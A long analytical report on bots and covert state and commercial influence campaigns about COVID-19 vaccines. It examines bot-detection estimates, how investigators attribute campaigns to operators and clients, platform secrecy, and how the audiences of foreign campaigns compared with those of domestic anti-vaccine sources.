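The researchers attributed the fall in anti-vaccine bots to Twitter's decision in December to remove false claims about COVID-19 vaccines. This explanation is reasonable, but the January labels are the least certain, because the software's average confidence in its anti-vaccine labels fell from 85 to 67 per cent. Hashtags could also cause labelling errors. In the first week of December alone, pro-vaccine accounts used #antivaxxers 1,459 times, often to mock or argue with opponents.

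### "I'm getting vaccinated" and "I'm not getting vaccinated"

*Bots' Activity on COVID-19 Pro and Anti-Vaccination Networks* (Ruiz-Núñez, Segado-Fernández and colleagues, 2022), a smaller Spanish-language study, gives clearer numbers. The researchers collected tweets from 24 December 2020 to 30 April 2021 that used #yomevacuno ("I'm getting vaccinated") or #yonomevacuno ("I'm not getting vaccinated"), with or without the hash sign. They classed accounts with a Botometer score of 0.76 or above as bots.

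| | Pro-vaccine network | Anti-vaccine network |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts scored | 2,583 | 4,663 |
| Accounts classed as bots | 162 (6.3%) | 420 (9.0%) |
| Bots' share of messages | 6.0% | 9.4% |
| Bots' share of likes and retweets | 4.3% | 4.8% |
| Likes and retweets per bot message | 136 | 0.65 |
| Likes and retweets per human message | 194 | 1.33 |

In both networks, bots received less engagement per message than people did, but the study's abstract still says the pro-vaccine bots had significant influence. The study classified two of the five best-connected accounts in the pro-vaccine network as bots, each with a bot score of 0.84. One described itself as a political activist and could easily have been a person who posted very often.

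The abstract also gives much higher shares of bots than the results do, with 14.3 per cent for the pro-vaccine network and 16.2 per cent for the other. Botometer could not score 240 accounts in the first network and 376 in the second. Counting all of those as bots would give 14.2 and 15.8 per cent, so the abstract's figures may come from an earlier calculation that did something similar. The lower figures are safer because an account that Botometer could not score is not necessarily a bot.

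Even the lower figures may be too high. If Botometer caught 90 per cent of the bots and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the people, bots would make up about 1.5 per cent of the pro-vaccine network and 4.7 per cent of the anti-vaccine one. If it wrongly flagged 9 per cent of the people, there might have been no bots at all. But Ruiz-Núñez and colleagues warn that Botometer has difficulty with accounts that are only partly automated, which could make their count too low. They did not check a sample of the accounts by hand, which would have helped to show whether the figures were too high or too low.

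Many of the supposed bots posted little about vaccines. In the anti-vaccine network, the researchers classed 27 per cent of the bots' messages as anti-vaccine, 13 per cent as conspiracy theories and 4 per cent as denial of the pandemic. A third took no clear position, and most of the rest were political. In the pro-vaccine network, about half of the bots' messages were political and only 11 per cent promoted vaccination. A few bots in each network posted against its main position.

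### Why the estimates differ

The share of accounts classed as bots depends on the topic studied as well as the detection software. *Social Bots' Role in the COVID-19 Pandemic Discussion on Twitter* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2023) also used Botometer, but classed 22 per cent of accounts as bots. It covered the pandemic in general and found that bots focused more than people did on public health news. A broad search probably picks up many automated news feeds, while a hashtag that means "I'm not getting vaccinated" mostly attracts people who want to state their position.

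Studies also differ in whether they count accounts, tweets or engagement. Suppose that ten bots post 50 tweets each and 90 people post five each. The bots are 10 per cent of the accounts but produce 53 per cent of the tweets, and if nobody responds to them, they receive none of the engagement. A headline could correctly give any of these three figures as the bots' share of the conversation.

The result can also depend on when accounts are scored and which cut-off is chosen. A study that scores accounts after Twitter has removed the worst offenders will find fewer bots than one that scores them before. In *Limited Role of Bots in Spreading Vaccine-Critical Information Among Active Twitter Users*, Dunn, Surian and colleagues (2020) used data from 2017 to 2019 and concluded that bots played a smaller role among American users than the publicity for Broniatowski's study had suggested.

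### Did bots write half of all pandemic tweets?

In May 2020, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University said that about 45 per cent of the more than 200 million coronavirus tweets they had studied came from accounts that behaved more like bots than people, according to Michigan Public. It also reported that nearly half of the *accounts* were probably bots, which is a different claim, because a small share of accounts can post a large share of tweets. The Independent's headline, "Covid-19 conspiracy bots could be responsible for half of all virus tweets", linked the tweet figure to conspiracy theories.

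About a dozen news outlets claimed that bots produced more than half of all coronavirus content on Twitter. Bloomberg's *We Can't Blame Covid-19 Misinformation on Bots* (2020) called the statistic "not quite true" and said the outlets had relied on a press release. Twitter users shared the articles hundreds of thousands of times, and Hillary Clinton's tweet about them received more than 50,000 interactions.

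The study was unpublished when these stories appeared (ZME Science, 2020), so outsiders could not check its methods. Tsai (2020), a technology blogger, collected some of the criticism. The programmer Darius Kazemi complained that the researchers had previously used a "very loose and nearly useless" definition of a bot. He pointed to an informal check of accounts they had flagged in April, which found that some belonged to people who posted videos of themselves talking.

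Another reported figure is hard to believe as it stands. According to Fox Business' *Twitter bots propel coronavirus reopening discussion*, 34 per cent of tweets about "reopening America" came from definite bots and 66 per cent from accounts that were "possibly humans with bot assistants". Those shares total 100 per cent, which would leave no tweets from people posting without bots. The percentages may refer only to tweets from accounts that the researchers had already flagged.

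*Human security as biosecurity* (Albert, Baez and Rutland, 2021) later stated that bots were responsible for 70 per cent of COVID-19 information on Twitter. That is higher than the 45 to 60 per cent of accounts that the Carnegie Mellon researchers had suggested. The paper cites the writer Marineau, apparently for an article in The Conversation that uses "bot" for false accounts controlled "manually or by computers", a definition that includes human trolls.

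In *Bots and Misinformation Spread on Social Media*, Himelein-Wachowiak, Giorgi and colleagues (2021) found that up to 66 per cent of the known bots they examined were discussing COVID-19. This figure does not measure how much of the COVID-19 discussion came from bots.

None of these figures measures how many vaccine tweets came from bots. The Carnegie Mellon data ended months before any country approved a vaccine, and covered everything from lockdowns to supposed cures. The announcement shows at most that software found automated behaviour in accounts that posted a large share of general pandemic tweets.

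### Automated, deceptive or working for a state

People who call an account a "Russian bot" are claiming that software runs it, that it deceives people, and that it works for the Russian state, and each claim needs its own evidence. Bellingcat's *How (Not) To Report On Russian Disinformation* (2020) notes that the phrase has become a common insult for anyone with a disagreeable opinion, and that many real bots are useful. One, for example, automatically reported what Trump administration officials were doing on Twitter.

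| Account | Automated? | Deceptive? | Working for a state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot reporting officials' Twitter activity | Yes | No | No known link |
| Embassy account with scheduled posts | Partly | Not about its sponsor | Yes |
| Fazze's Instagram accounts | Probably | Yes | Unknown |
| Internet Research Agency trolls | Often human-run | Yes | Yes, through a company |

Posting patterns can provide evidence that an account is automated. To show deception, an investigator also needs to know something about the operator, such as whether an account presented as a Filipino's is run by a contractor in Florida. Ferrara writes that most bots try to hide their automation, which is a form of deception, but advertisers have as much reason to do this as governments.

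Kathleen Carley, who led the Carnegie Mellon research, said the activity "definitely matches the Russian and Chinese playbooks", but that substantiating this would take enormous resources. She told VICE News, "We can't prove attribution." A resemblance to known tactics is weak evidence of state involvement because advertisers and activists can use the same tactics. Broniatowski and colleagues could call their trolls Russian because Twitter had already identified the accounts. Blane and Ruiz-Núñez had no such list of identified accounts for the vaccine tweets of 2020 and 2021, and neither team attributed its bots to a government.

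## How investigators decide who is behind a campaign

To attribute a campaign, investigators ask whether the accounts are fake, whether someone runs them together, who operates them, and who ordered or paid for the work. Outsiders can often spot fake accounts and coordination from public posts. Identifying the operator usually requires a platform's login records, and identifying the client requires a contract, a payment record or a person willing to talk. The US military's campaign is the only covert vaccine campaign for which all four answers are public, because officials confirmed it.

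### Two investigations that named nobody

A platform can remove a network without knowing who runs it. In July 2018, Facebook shut down 32 pages and accounts, and its security chief, Alex Stamos, explained why the company would not name a culprit (Facebook, 2018). Some evidence pointed to the Internet Research Agency, the Russian troll company. A known agency account had been an administrator of one of the pages, and the operators used similar methods. But genuine political groups had also interacted with the agency's content, and its methods were public knowledge, partly because Facebook had described them. Stamos concluded that the operators could be the agency with better security, or someone else copying it.

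Serrato and Schafer (2020) stopped at a similar point in *Reply All*. Serrato's employer, the London research group Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), collected data on 828,646 Twitter followers of two Chinese officials. He then examined 5,156 accounts that had joined between 13 and 23 March 2020 and tweeted more than ten times. Nearly 65 per cent of their tweets were replies, many of which insulted President Trump, Taiwan's president or Western news organisations, sometimes in identical words. The number of new accounts peaked on 17 March, the day Chinese officials rebuked Trump for saying "China virus".

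ISD rightly said it could not attribute the activity to "any specific state or non-state actor". Most of the followers' accounts from 2020 were created between 10am and 10pm Beijing time, but Taiwan, Singapore and the Philippines share that time, and most people are awake during those hours. More than 150,000 followers had unusually long strings of digits in their usernames, but Twitter had been adding digits to new usernames since August 2018. Trump's phrase also gave real Chinese people a reason to join and complain that week. The identical replies are harder to explain innocently. They suggest coordination but don't show who arranged it.

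### What each kind of evidence can show

Login and device records are usually the best evidence of who operates an account, and usually only the platform has them. X used such records to trace accounts to Tampa. But an operator can connect through another country or a stranger's hacked computer, so Facebook warns against simply blaming the owner of the internet address used to register an account.

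Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory noted that Facebook's public information listed the administrators of four of the American network's Central Asian pages as being in France, although Meta said the network came from the United States. Some of the invented people in that group had pictures of Paris on their profiles, so the French location was probably part of the disguise.

Financial records can show who hired the operator of a campaign. *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026) ranks them among the clearest evidence because payments are harder to disguise than behaviour. But banks and advertising companies hold most of these records, and investigators often need a court order to see them. The information Facebook published about Fazze's payments is of little help. The network had spent about $200 on advertisements in total,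 in dollars, euros and roubles, and none of the spending Facebook found was for the vaccine campaign.

Public website records can provide some evidence of who runs a site. After the EU banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in 2022, ISD looked for substitute sites. It required each one to match known RT sites in at least two ways, such as using the same server and the same Google account for measuring visitors. Unrelated sites often share a server, but they have little reason to send their visitor figures to the same account.

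Single matches are much weaker evidence. Smith and colleagues note that the website of a foundation connected with Yevgeny Prigozhin, who founded the Internet Research Agency, shares a server address with about 1,700 other sites and renews a free security certificate roughly every 90 days. Both are ordinary features of a cheap website, and the issuer's certificates lasted 90 days. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that such details prove nothing individually, and the foundation's known connection to Prigozhin is far better evidence than its certificate.

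Anyone who can see the posts can check their language and timing, but these clues are easy to misread. Meta reported that the American network posted mainly during business hours on the US east coast. In the data that Graphika and Stanford analysed, activity typically peaked between 12:00 and 18:00 GMT. That is morning and early afternoon in Florida, afternoon in London, and evening in Central Asia, when a local news page might want to post. The hours fit Meta's conclusion but are not enough to establish it. An operator can also schedule posts or hire someone who speaks another language.

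Similar messages are the easiest evidence to find, but also the easiest to fake. Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023) warns that governments sometimes make a campaign look like another country's work, and that several countries often have the same goals. Similar posts can mislead even when no one is trying to deceive investigators. Accounts from Russian, Chinese and Iranian campaigns seemed to be coordinating until Pantè and colleagues compared them with ordinary users.

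Facebook distinguishes between sharing public material and sharing a secret. Fazze's table of deaths appeared after the public tweet by Sputnik V's sellers. It would be much stronger evidence of a connection to them if it had appeared before. The AstraZeneca document is a better clue because far fewer people had the full document than could read a tweet. Finding out who gave it to Fazze could help identify the client.

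Investigators disagree about whether to consider who benefits. Microsoft treats possible beneficiaries as evidence, as do Smith and colleagues. Facebook said in 2018 that a company should not comment publicly on a state's political motives, because it lacks the informants and intercepted communications that intelligence agencies have. Motive can shorten a list of suspects, but it would not have settled the Fazze case, in which several parties could have gained.

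Insiders can say who gave the orders, and often journalists persuade them to talk. But an insider may exaggerate, hold a grudge or know only part of the story, and readers cannot question an anonymous source. An official admission is more reliable when it damages the government that makes it, since few governments would admit to an embarrassing campaign they had not run. Officials can admit one part of a campaign and deny another, though, as the Pentagon did.

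### What "high confidence" means

Investigators seldom have proof, so they state how confident they are. Microsoft uses three levels of confidence taken from American intelligence reports. High confidence means the information is good enough for a solid judgment, though the judgment may still be wrong. Moderate confidence means the information is plausible but has too little corroboration, and low confidence means the information is fragmentary or its sources are doubtful.

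Not all organisations use these words the same way. Smith and colleagues compared several scales by converting them to scores out of 100. A score of 70 counts as "medium" in STIX, a common format for exchanging reports about online threats, but as "high" in their version of Microsoft's scale. Microsoft's own paper defines its levels only in words.

Attributions also differ in how specific they are. "Actors based in" a country identifies only a place, while "individuals associated with" an organisation is more specific but, as Smith and colleagues point out, leaves open whether those people were carrying out government policy. Meta used the second phrase for both the US military and Chinese law enforcement. In the American case, officers and diplomats later said that commanders had wanted the campaign. No comparable witness has spoken publicly about the Chinese Spamouflage videos on Pfizer's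 vaccine.

### How far the public evidence goes

The table leaves out embassies and state broadcasters, which post under their own names.

| Case | Fake accounts? | Run together? | Operator | Who ordered or paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US military, Central Asia and Middle East | Yes | Yes | Central Command and contractors | US military, according to officials |
| US military, Philippines | Yes | Yes | Probably contractors; Pentagon denies responsibility for quoted posts | US military admits messaging against Sinovac |
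| Fazze | Yes | Yes | Fazze, part of AdNow | Unknown |
| Spamouflage | Yes | Yes | People linked to Chinese police, on unpublished evidence | State backing likely; nobody identified for the Pfizer videos |
| "Wilson Edwards" | Yes | Yes | Partly traced to people at Sichuan Silence | Unknown |
| Four websites tied to Russian intelligence | Not the main issue | Not shown | Partly known | Russian intelligence, on mostly secret evidence |
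| Virus-origin network found in 2026 | Probably | Yes | Probably Chinese speakers | Unknown |
| Pro-Beijing reply network, 2020 | Many, probably | Probably | Unknown | Unknown |
| Vaccine accounts flagged by statistical models | Unknown | Uncertain | Unknown | Unknown |

The strongest evidence about the American accounts and the clearest admission concern different regions. X's login records cover the Central Command accounts, but Pentagon spokesman Pete Nguyen refused to answer questions about vaccine messages in Central Asia and the Middle East, according to Reuters. Only an unnamed senior official acknowledged that the military had secretly disparaged China's vaccine in the developing world. Nguyen did make an on-the-record admission about the Philippines, but the link to particular accounts is weaker there.

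Even with that gap, the evidence of who was responsible is stronger for this case than for any other covert campaign in this report. Former officials named the general who had pressed for the campaign, described the objections to it and explained its purpose. With login records alone, investigators could have traced the accounts to a building in Tampa without learning whether the people inside were following orders.

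### Hiring a firm hides the client

Investigators traced the Fazze campaign to the contractor but not to the client. Facebook observed that hiring a firm lets the person who benefits from a campaign hide their involvement. Everything a platform can see, from logins to advertising accounts, may belong to the firm, and the firm's employees may not know who the client is.

The Pentagon also used a contractor, General Dynamics IT. But unlike a private client, a government department has to account for its spending, so reporters could find public contracts, and a later audit examined the company's work.

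Investigators sometimes identify a firm behind a network only after announcing the network's takedown. In September 2022, Meta reported that a network imitating European newspapers came from Russia. Less than three months later, Meta (2022) linked the network to two Russian companies, Structura National Technologies and Social Design Agency. Identifying a contractor does not establish who hired it.

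Some researchers try to rate a state's responsibility for a campaign even when they cannot prove that it gave an order. They use a ten-step scale that Jason Healey devised for cyberattacks. The scale runs from attacks that a government tries to stop up to attacks by its own forces. Facebook placed the Russian military hackers of 2016 at the top, and said most people seemed to put the Internet Research Agency somewhere between "state-encouraged" and "state-ordered".

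The lower steps can make weak evidence sound stronger than it is. According to Smith and colleagues, signs of a "state-encouraged" campaign include officials repeating its claims and messages that match government policy. Fazze might qualify because its memes and table resembled material from Russian state television and the Sputnik V account. Yet a private client could have paid Fazze to borrow that material. To show that a state coordinated or ordered the work, investigators would need evidence such as a contract, messages or payments, and nobody has published any.

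### Evidence that platforms keep to themselves

When Twitter and Meta removed the American network in 2022, they gave researchers posts and account details but not the technical evidence from their investigations. Twitter listed the "presumptive countries of origin" as the United States and Great Britain, while Meta listed only the United States. Neither company said in its label that a government was involved, and neither explained why only Twitter listed Britain. In November, Meta reported that the network had paid for advertisements in dollars and pounds, which may partly explain the difference.

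"Country of origin" could mean where the operators logged in, where their company was registered or where investigators thought the client was. The wording is cautious, but newspapers can easily report a campaign "from Russia" as one carried out by the Russian state.

The secrecy has some justification. Login records contain private information, and an operator who learns how a platform caught one network can avoid the same mistake next time. Facebook said it had expected the Internet Research Agency to change its methods after being named, and the better-hidden accounts of 2018 were consistent with that. But outsiders cannot check the platform's reasoning or see what it left out. The company also decides which findings to announce and when. Facebook, for example, said nothing publicly about the American accounts for two years.

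Some of the best evidence about Spamouflage is Meta's finding that its scattered operators "appeared to be centrally provisioned with internet access and content" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2023), but outsiders cannot test it.

Hybrid CoE's *Attribution of information influence operations is broken* summarises one proposed remedy. It comes from a study by the Helsinki centre, which researches covert threats to European and NATO countries, and NATO's communications centre in Riga. The study argues that if governments and companies with secret evidence want people to see their attributions as apolitical, they need independent researchers to reach conclusions from public evidence. Such research would help most in identifying fake accounts and coordination. There may be no public evidence of who the client is, so for that question it would be more useful to let a few outside auditors inspect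 the platform's records under confidentiality rules.

### Who gets investigated

Most of the investigators in these cases work in Western countries, and Western governments fund some of them. Smith and colleagues wrote their guide for NATO's centre in Riga and a Ukrainian government centre, and tested it only on Russian campaigns. Pantè and colleagues had support from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Funding can influence which campaigns people study, but it doesn't make a finding wrong, and Pantè and colleagues' results undermined a claim that rival states were working together.

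Governments have a more obvious bias, since they have reason to expose their rivals' campaigns and hide their own. In a court complaint, the US Justice Department accused Chinese intelligence operatives of using fake accounts to spread the Fort Detrick story, TimesLIVE reports, but the Pentagon kept its own review's findings about the vaccine campaign from the public. China's foreign ministry told Reuters that it had long accused the United States of manipulating social media, but had no comment on the complaint about Chinese operatives.

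*Unheard Voice* is the best evidence against the charge that Western researchers protect their own side. Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory, both American, published it although it embarrassed the Pentagon. In December 2020, they had also reported on a network that targeted African countries and that Facebook linked to people associated with the French military.

However, Twitter and Meta chose the accounts and supplied the data for *Unheard Voice*, so its publication does not show that the researchers had been looking for American campaigns as hard as for Russian ones. They wrote that their field had, with few exceptions, "overwhelmingly focused" on authoritarian governments. They also missed the Philippine campaign.

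The charge is therefore partly right. It gives little reason to doubt that Fazze ran its accounts or that Spamouflage's accounts were fake, because others could check much of the evidence. But the number of known campaigns is not enough to establish that Russia or China ran more than the United States did. They may have, but the number also depends on where researchers looked, which languages they could read and what platforms chose to share.

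### Three investigating bodies close

Stamos, who had written Facebook's explanation in 2018, founded the Stanford Internet Observatory in 2019. In 2021 the observatory led the Virality Project, in which Graphika, DFRLab and others tracked claims about COVID-19 vaccines and reported some of them to platforms. This work and similar work on elections made the observatory a target for Republicans in Congress and for people whose posts platforms had removed.

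Critics argued that such bodies helped the government censor Americans indirectly. The US constitution stops officials from suppressing most lawful speech, but a platform that fears regulation may remove a post after a hint from an agency or from researchers who work with one. The most awkward evidence the critics cited was a Virality Project message to Twitter, which the journalist Matt Taibbi published in March 2023. It listed true stories of vaccine side effects among the material that could increase hesitancy.

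Stanford replied that the project had not asked Twitter to remove posts about side effects, and that platforms made their own decisions. Defenders argued that researchers also have free speech, including the right to tell a company that they think a post is misleading. In June 2024 the Supreme Court voted six to three to reject *Murthy v. Missouri*, a lawsuit against federal officials. The majority found that the plaintiffs had not shown a sufficient link between official pressure and how platforms treated their posts. It did not decide whether any official had broken the law.

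Critics also complained that the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which countered foreign propaganda, had given a grant to the Global Disinformation Index, a British group that rated several conservative American news sites as risky for advertisers. The department said the grant was for work abroad. Critics blamed the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force when Facebook and Twitter restricted a New York Post story about Hunter Biden's laptop, because the task force had warned platforms about possible foreign leaks before the 2020 election. Facebook said the warnings had been general.

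All three bodies have since closed or given up this work. In June 2024, the newsletter Platformer reported that Stanford was dismantling the Observatory. The university denied this and said work on child safety and other harms would continue, but Stamos and DiResta had left and the Observatory's election research had ended. The Global Engagement Center closed that December after Congress failed to renew its authority, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio shut its smaller successor in April 2025. Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI task force in February 2025, citing other priorities and the risk of political abuse.

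The critics' case is strongest against the reporting of ordinary people's posts, because some of those posts were true and the people who wrote them were not pretending to be anyone else. Their case is much weaker against tracing fake accounts to foreign governments, which can be done without judging whether a claim about vaccines is true. The closures ended or reduced both kinds of work.

The loss of the FBI team matters most for identifying clients. In 2018 Facebook gave its unsolved case to US law enforcement because, Stamos wrote, the authorities had much more information. Facebook also described working with the task force and said that tips from governments helped it attribute suspicious activity. The FBI can still obtain bank records in a criminal case, but it no longer has a unit dedicated to investigating influence campaigns.

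The dispute has since spread to Europe. In December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, including the head of the Global Disinformation Index, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor. A year later, EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026), the newsletter of a Brussels research group, still listed "US attacks on counter-disinformation" among its subjects. In the United States, DiResta, DFRLab and FDD were still publishing independent investigations in 2026, though without access to platforms' login records.

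Some European governments are building their own capacity to deal with foreign manipulation. EU DisinfoLab reports that the OECD has set out how the Netherlands could create a government unit for this, using France, Lithuania and Sweden as models. The French unit, Viginum, looks for foreign interference in France, so its work would clearly cover an offer like Fazze's to French YouTubers but not an American campaign aimed at Filipinos. Finding a campaign like that would probably still depend on a platform, a reporter or the Philippine government.

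## How the campaigns' audiences compared with those of home-grown anti-vaccine accounts

As far as anyone has measured, the covert campaigns had much smaller audiences than American anti-vaccine activists did, and some ordinary news stories had larger audiences than either. One newspaper report about a doctor's death got nearly 55 million views on Facebook in early 2021. Open state channels, such as RT's Spanish service, also did far better than the fake accounts. These comparisons are rough because researchers have measured different things, and because most of the figures for domestic sources come from the United States, whereas Fazze mainly targeted India and Latin America, and the US military targeted Asia and the Middle East.

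### Followers, engagement, views and people

Suppose an account with 50,000 followers posts a meme. Facebook shows it to 1,000 people, five times each, and 20 of them like it. One researcher could report an audience of 50,000 followers, another 5,000 views and a third 20 likes, although the meme reached 1,000 people. The ratios between these figures vary from post to post, so researchers cannot convert one into another without more information.

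Adding up the followers of several accounts counts some people more than once. By December 2020, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had counted 59.2 million followers for 425 anti-vaccine accounts across several platforms. Someone who followed the same activist on Facebook, Instagram and Twitter would count three times. In a July briefing, the Virality Project (2021), the research coalition led from Stanford, repeated a news report that attributed this total to just twelve users and described it as 59 million people.

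Engagement shows that somebody noticed a post, but not whether they approved of it. People who mocked Fazze's chimpanzee memes added to the memes' engagement. The Virality Project's final report, *Memes, Magnets and Microchips* (2022), calls engagement an imperfect metric and gives every kind of response equal weight. Engagement is somewhat related to reach, because Facebook and Twitter use it to decide which posts to show to more people.

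Views are closer to what most people mean by an audience, but a large total can be misleading. Nieman Lab, which covers journalism, discussed an estimate that a group of health misinformation sources had received 3.8 billion views on Facebook in a year. Facebook had 2.9 billion monthly users, so that was about 1.3 views per user over the year. Whether that is a lot depends on how many posts a typical user sees in a year. The views may also have been spread unevenly, so that a few million people saw such posts every day while most users saw none.

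Usually only the platform can calculate the most useful figure, the number of people exposed. Tech Policy Press' *Fact Checking Facebook's Latest Disinformation Campaign* reports that when an interviewer asked Mark Zuckerberg how many people had seen COVID-19 misinformation on Facebook, he gave the number who had used the company's information tools. It adds that executives had refused to support a project to find out how many had seen the misinformation. Ghaffary (2021), in *Facebook isn't sharing enough data about Covid-19 vaccine misinformation on its platform*, reported that researchers were not getting enough data to work it out themselves.

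### The "Disinformation Dozen"

The best-known claim about domestic sources is that twelve people were responsible for most anti-vaccine content on social media. It comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Disinformation Dozen* (2021), which put their share at up to 65 per cent. The twelve included Joseph Mercola, a physician with a popular health website, and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who became US health secretary in 2025. (One entry on the list is a couple, so there were really thirteen people.)

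The Center first chose the twelve for their large followings, frequent posts or fast growth. Its researchers then collected posts containing links from 30 anti-vaccine Facebook groups, ten of them private, between 1 February and 16 March 2021, which gave them 483 pieces of content. They credited a piece to one of the twelve if it featured that person or came from a connected website. They used CrowdTangle, Facebook's own research tool, to count how often people had posted or shared each piece anywhere on Facebook. The total was 689,404 times, and the twelve's material accounted for 503,896 of these, or 73 per cent.

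The researchers searched Twitter for anti-vaccine phrases and for tweets by known activists, and found 123,494 tweets. The twelve featured in only 17 per cent of them. The 65 per cent figure combines the two platforms, but it mostly reflects the Facebook result because about 85 per cent of the posts came from Facebook.

The method probably explains much of the difference between the platforms. On Facebook, the Center counted only links, which favoured people who ran websites, as Mercola and Kennedy did. A rumour about a neighbour's death that someone typed out would not have been counted. The Center also started with groups of committed activists, who were more likely than other users to share well-known activists' articles. Its 73 per cent is therefore a share of the links circulating in those groups, not of all anti-vaccine content on Facebook.

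Facebook raised similar objections that August. In *How We're Taking Action Against Vaccine Misinformation Superspreaders*, Monika Bickert (2021), Facebook's head of content policy, called the sample narrow and noted that some of the groups had as few as 2,500 members. She complained that the Center had not explained how it chose them or how it decided what was "anti-vax". She also said the twelve were responsible for only about 0.05 per cent of views of vaccine-related content on Facebook.

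Her objections to the sample are sound, but 0.05 per cent does not contradict 73 per cent, because the two figures are shares of different totals. Facebook's total was the views of all content about vaccines, including news and pro-vaccine messages. In one week of July 2021, according to the Virality Project, the most popular English-language Facebook post about COVID-19 vaccines was by the Indian actress Parineeti Chopra, celebrating her vaccination. It received 252,000 interactions, while Mercola's most popular post received 4,800. Chopra's post would count in Facebook's total but not in the Center's.

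Bickert also did not say what period the 0.05 per cent covered. When she gave the figure, Facebook had already removed more than three dozen pages, groups and accounts linked to the twelve and reduced the distribution of nearly two dozen others, so their share may have been higher in March. Both sides had an interest in the size of that share, since the Center wanted platforms to ban the twelve and Facebook was defending itself a month after President Biden had accused platforms of "killing people".

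A month after publishing *The Disinformation Dozen*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate reported in a sequel that vaccine disinformation the platforms had failed to stop had been viewed up to 29 million times. This figure is easier to compare with other audiences than a percentage, but it is an upper limit.

### What Facebook's own researchers found

Facebook's internal research supports a weaker version of the Center's claim. The D.C. Attorney General's office (2024) obtained about twenty of the company's studies by subpoena, after almost two years of litigation. In one segment of American users, 111 accounts accounted for half of the vaccine-hesitant content that people viewed. They made up 0.016 per cent of the accounts that posted such content, which implies that the segment had roughly 700,000 of them.

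The office says this result "aligned" with the Center's. It does show that a few accounts could dominate, but it concerns 111 accounts in a single segment of Facebook, while the Center's concerns twelve people across the whole platform. The content also differed, because Facebook's category of vaccine-hesitant content included religious objections and worries about how new the vaccines were, as well as misleading claims. The company warned that it had written the studies for staff who understood their limitations.

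The same documents point to an audience that most studies leave out, the people who read comments. Facebook's researchers described vaccine-hesitant material as "rampant" in comments and found it especially concentrated under posts by health authorities. Someone with no followers can reach a popular page's audience by commenting there. Fazze tried this on the pages of an American television station and a retirement community, so its follower count leaves out some of the people who could have seen its links.

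### Recurring influencers and a few foreign ones

The Virality Project followed far more sources than the Center did. From February to August 2021, its analysts searched the main platforms several times a week and opened a ticket for each misleading claim or story they found. They opened 911 tickets, 845 about specific incidents and the rest about broader themes. The posts they tracked received a median of 4.6 million interactions a week.

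More than a third of this engagement went to content spread mainly by "recurring actors", the Virality Project's term for people with large followings whose posts about vaccines repeatedly went viral. They included veteran anti-vaccine activists, wellness influencers, doctors who made unscientific claims and right-wing political commentators. They drew most of the engagement in the first half of the study, but became less important after that, most likely because platforms had begun to act against some of them. People interested in conspiracy theories more generally were the largest audience, with 37 per cent of engagement, ahead of the anti-vaccine movement itself.

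The project also watched for Russian, Chinese and Iranian activity, and concluded that the reach of this activity "appeared to be far less than that of domestic actors". One of its examples is the International Union of Virtual Media, a network that the US government says Iran's Revolutionary Guards own or control. In early 2020, before there were any COVID-19 vaccines, the network used fake news pages to blame the United States for the pandemic. One of its Instagram accounts tried to attract the attention of Ivanka Trump and the sprinter Usain Bolt, and gained 485 followers.

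A briefing by the Virality Project (2021) allows a more direct comparison because it gives views for foreign and domestic videos from the same week in July. An RT video warning that countries were pressuring "anti-vaxxers" to get vaccinated got more than 14,000 views across several posts and another 8,000 on YouTube. A video by the American conspiracy theorist Alex Jones about a government "strike force" coming to vaccinate children got over 106,000. A video from another American programme, which claimed that Pfizer's vaccine was almost entirely graphene oxide, got 133,000. The American videos each got about five or six times as many views as RT's, but the analysts picked these videos because they were notable, so they are not a representative sample.

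RT's video also seems to have been a partnership with an American, the conservative talk show host Wayne Dupree, who put it on his own website. Some of its viewers were probably Dupree's regular audience.

The project's conclusion about foreign actors has two limits. Its analysts started partly from lists of influencers from earlier research on the vaccine debate, which made it easier to find familiar activists than unknown accounts with foreign sponsors. They also concentrated on what Americans could see in English, Spanish and Chinese, so they would have had little reason to notice tweets in Tagalog or memes in Hindi.

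### V_V, a coordinated movement with no known state sponsor

Home-grown activists can be as organised as a state campaign. In December 2021 Meta, formerly Facebook, removed a network of accounts in Italy and France that it linked to V_V, an anti-vaccine conspiracy movement. Gleicher writes in *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* that the movement's members used real, duplicate and fake accounts to post masses of comments attacking doctors, journalists and elected officials. Meta calls this brigading, which means working together to harass or silence people through repeated comments or posts. Meta left some V_V content up, on the grounds that it was banning the harassment and not the movement.

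Meta attributed the network to V_V's supporters and did not mention a state. But the network had many of the features that investigators look for in state campaigns, including fake accounts, repetitive posting and activity in more than one country. A statistical search for coordinated accounts might well have detected it.

V_V's audience size is also hard to judge because Meta's announcement gives no figure for its followers or views. Such a figure would miss much of the campaign's potential effect, since a few hundred hostile comments could persuade a doctor to stop posting about vaccines even if hardly anyone else read them.

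### A true story with 55 million views

Neither activists nor foreign states had the largest audiences for doubts about vaccines. A 2024 study in *Science* by Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand used Facebook's data on 13,206 widely viewed links about vaccines from January to March 2021. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), these links received 2.7 billion views. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation received 0.3 per cent of the views, and links to low-credibility sites received 5.1 per cent.

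Facebook had about 233 million users in the United States, according to CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. The average user therefore saw about twelve of these links in three months. The flagged links got 8.7 million views, or one view for every 27 users.

The most-viewed link was a Chicago Tribune story about a healthy doctor who had died two weeks after receiving a COVID-19 vaccine. It got 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined. CIDRAP says that over a fifth of Facebook's American users saw it. The story was accurate and made clear that the cause of death was uncertain, but many people would have seen only the headline. According to The Financial Gazette's *Covid*, the Tribune later added that a medical examiner had found too little evidence to say whether the vaccine was responsible.

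Like RT's headline about deaths in a Spanish nursing home, the Tribune's headline left readers to infer a cause. The Tribune had no known interest in selling a rival vaccine, and an unexplained death is a legitimate news story. But the story reached about as large an audience as someone trying to frighten Americans about vaccines could have hoped for.

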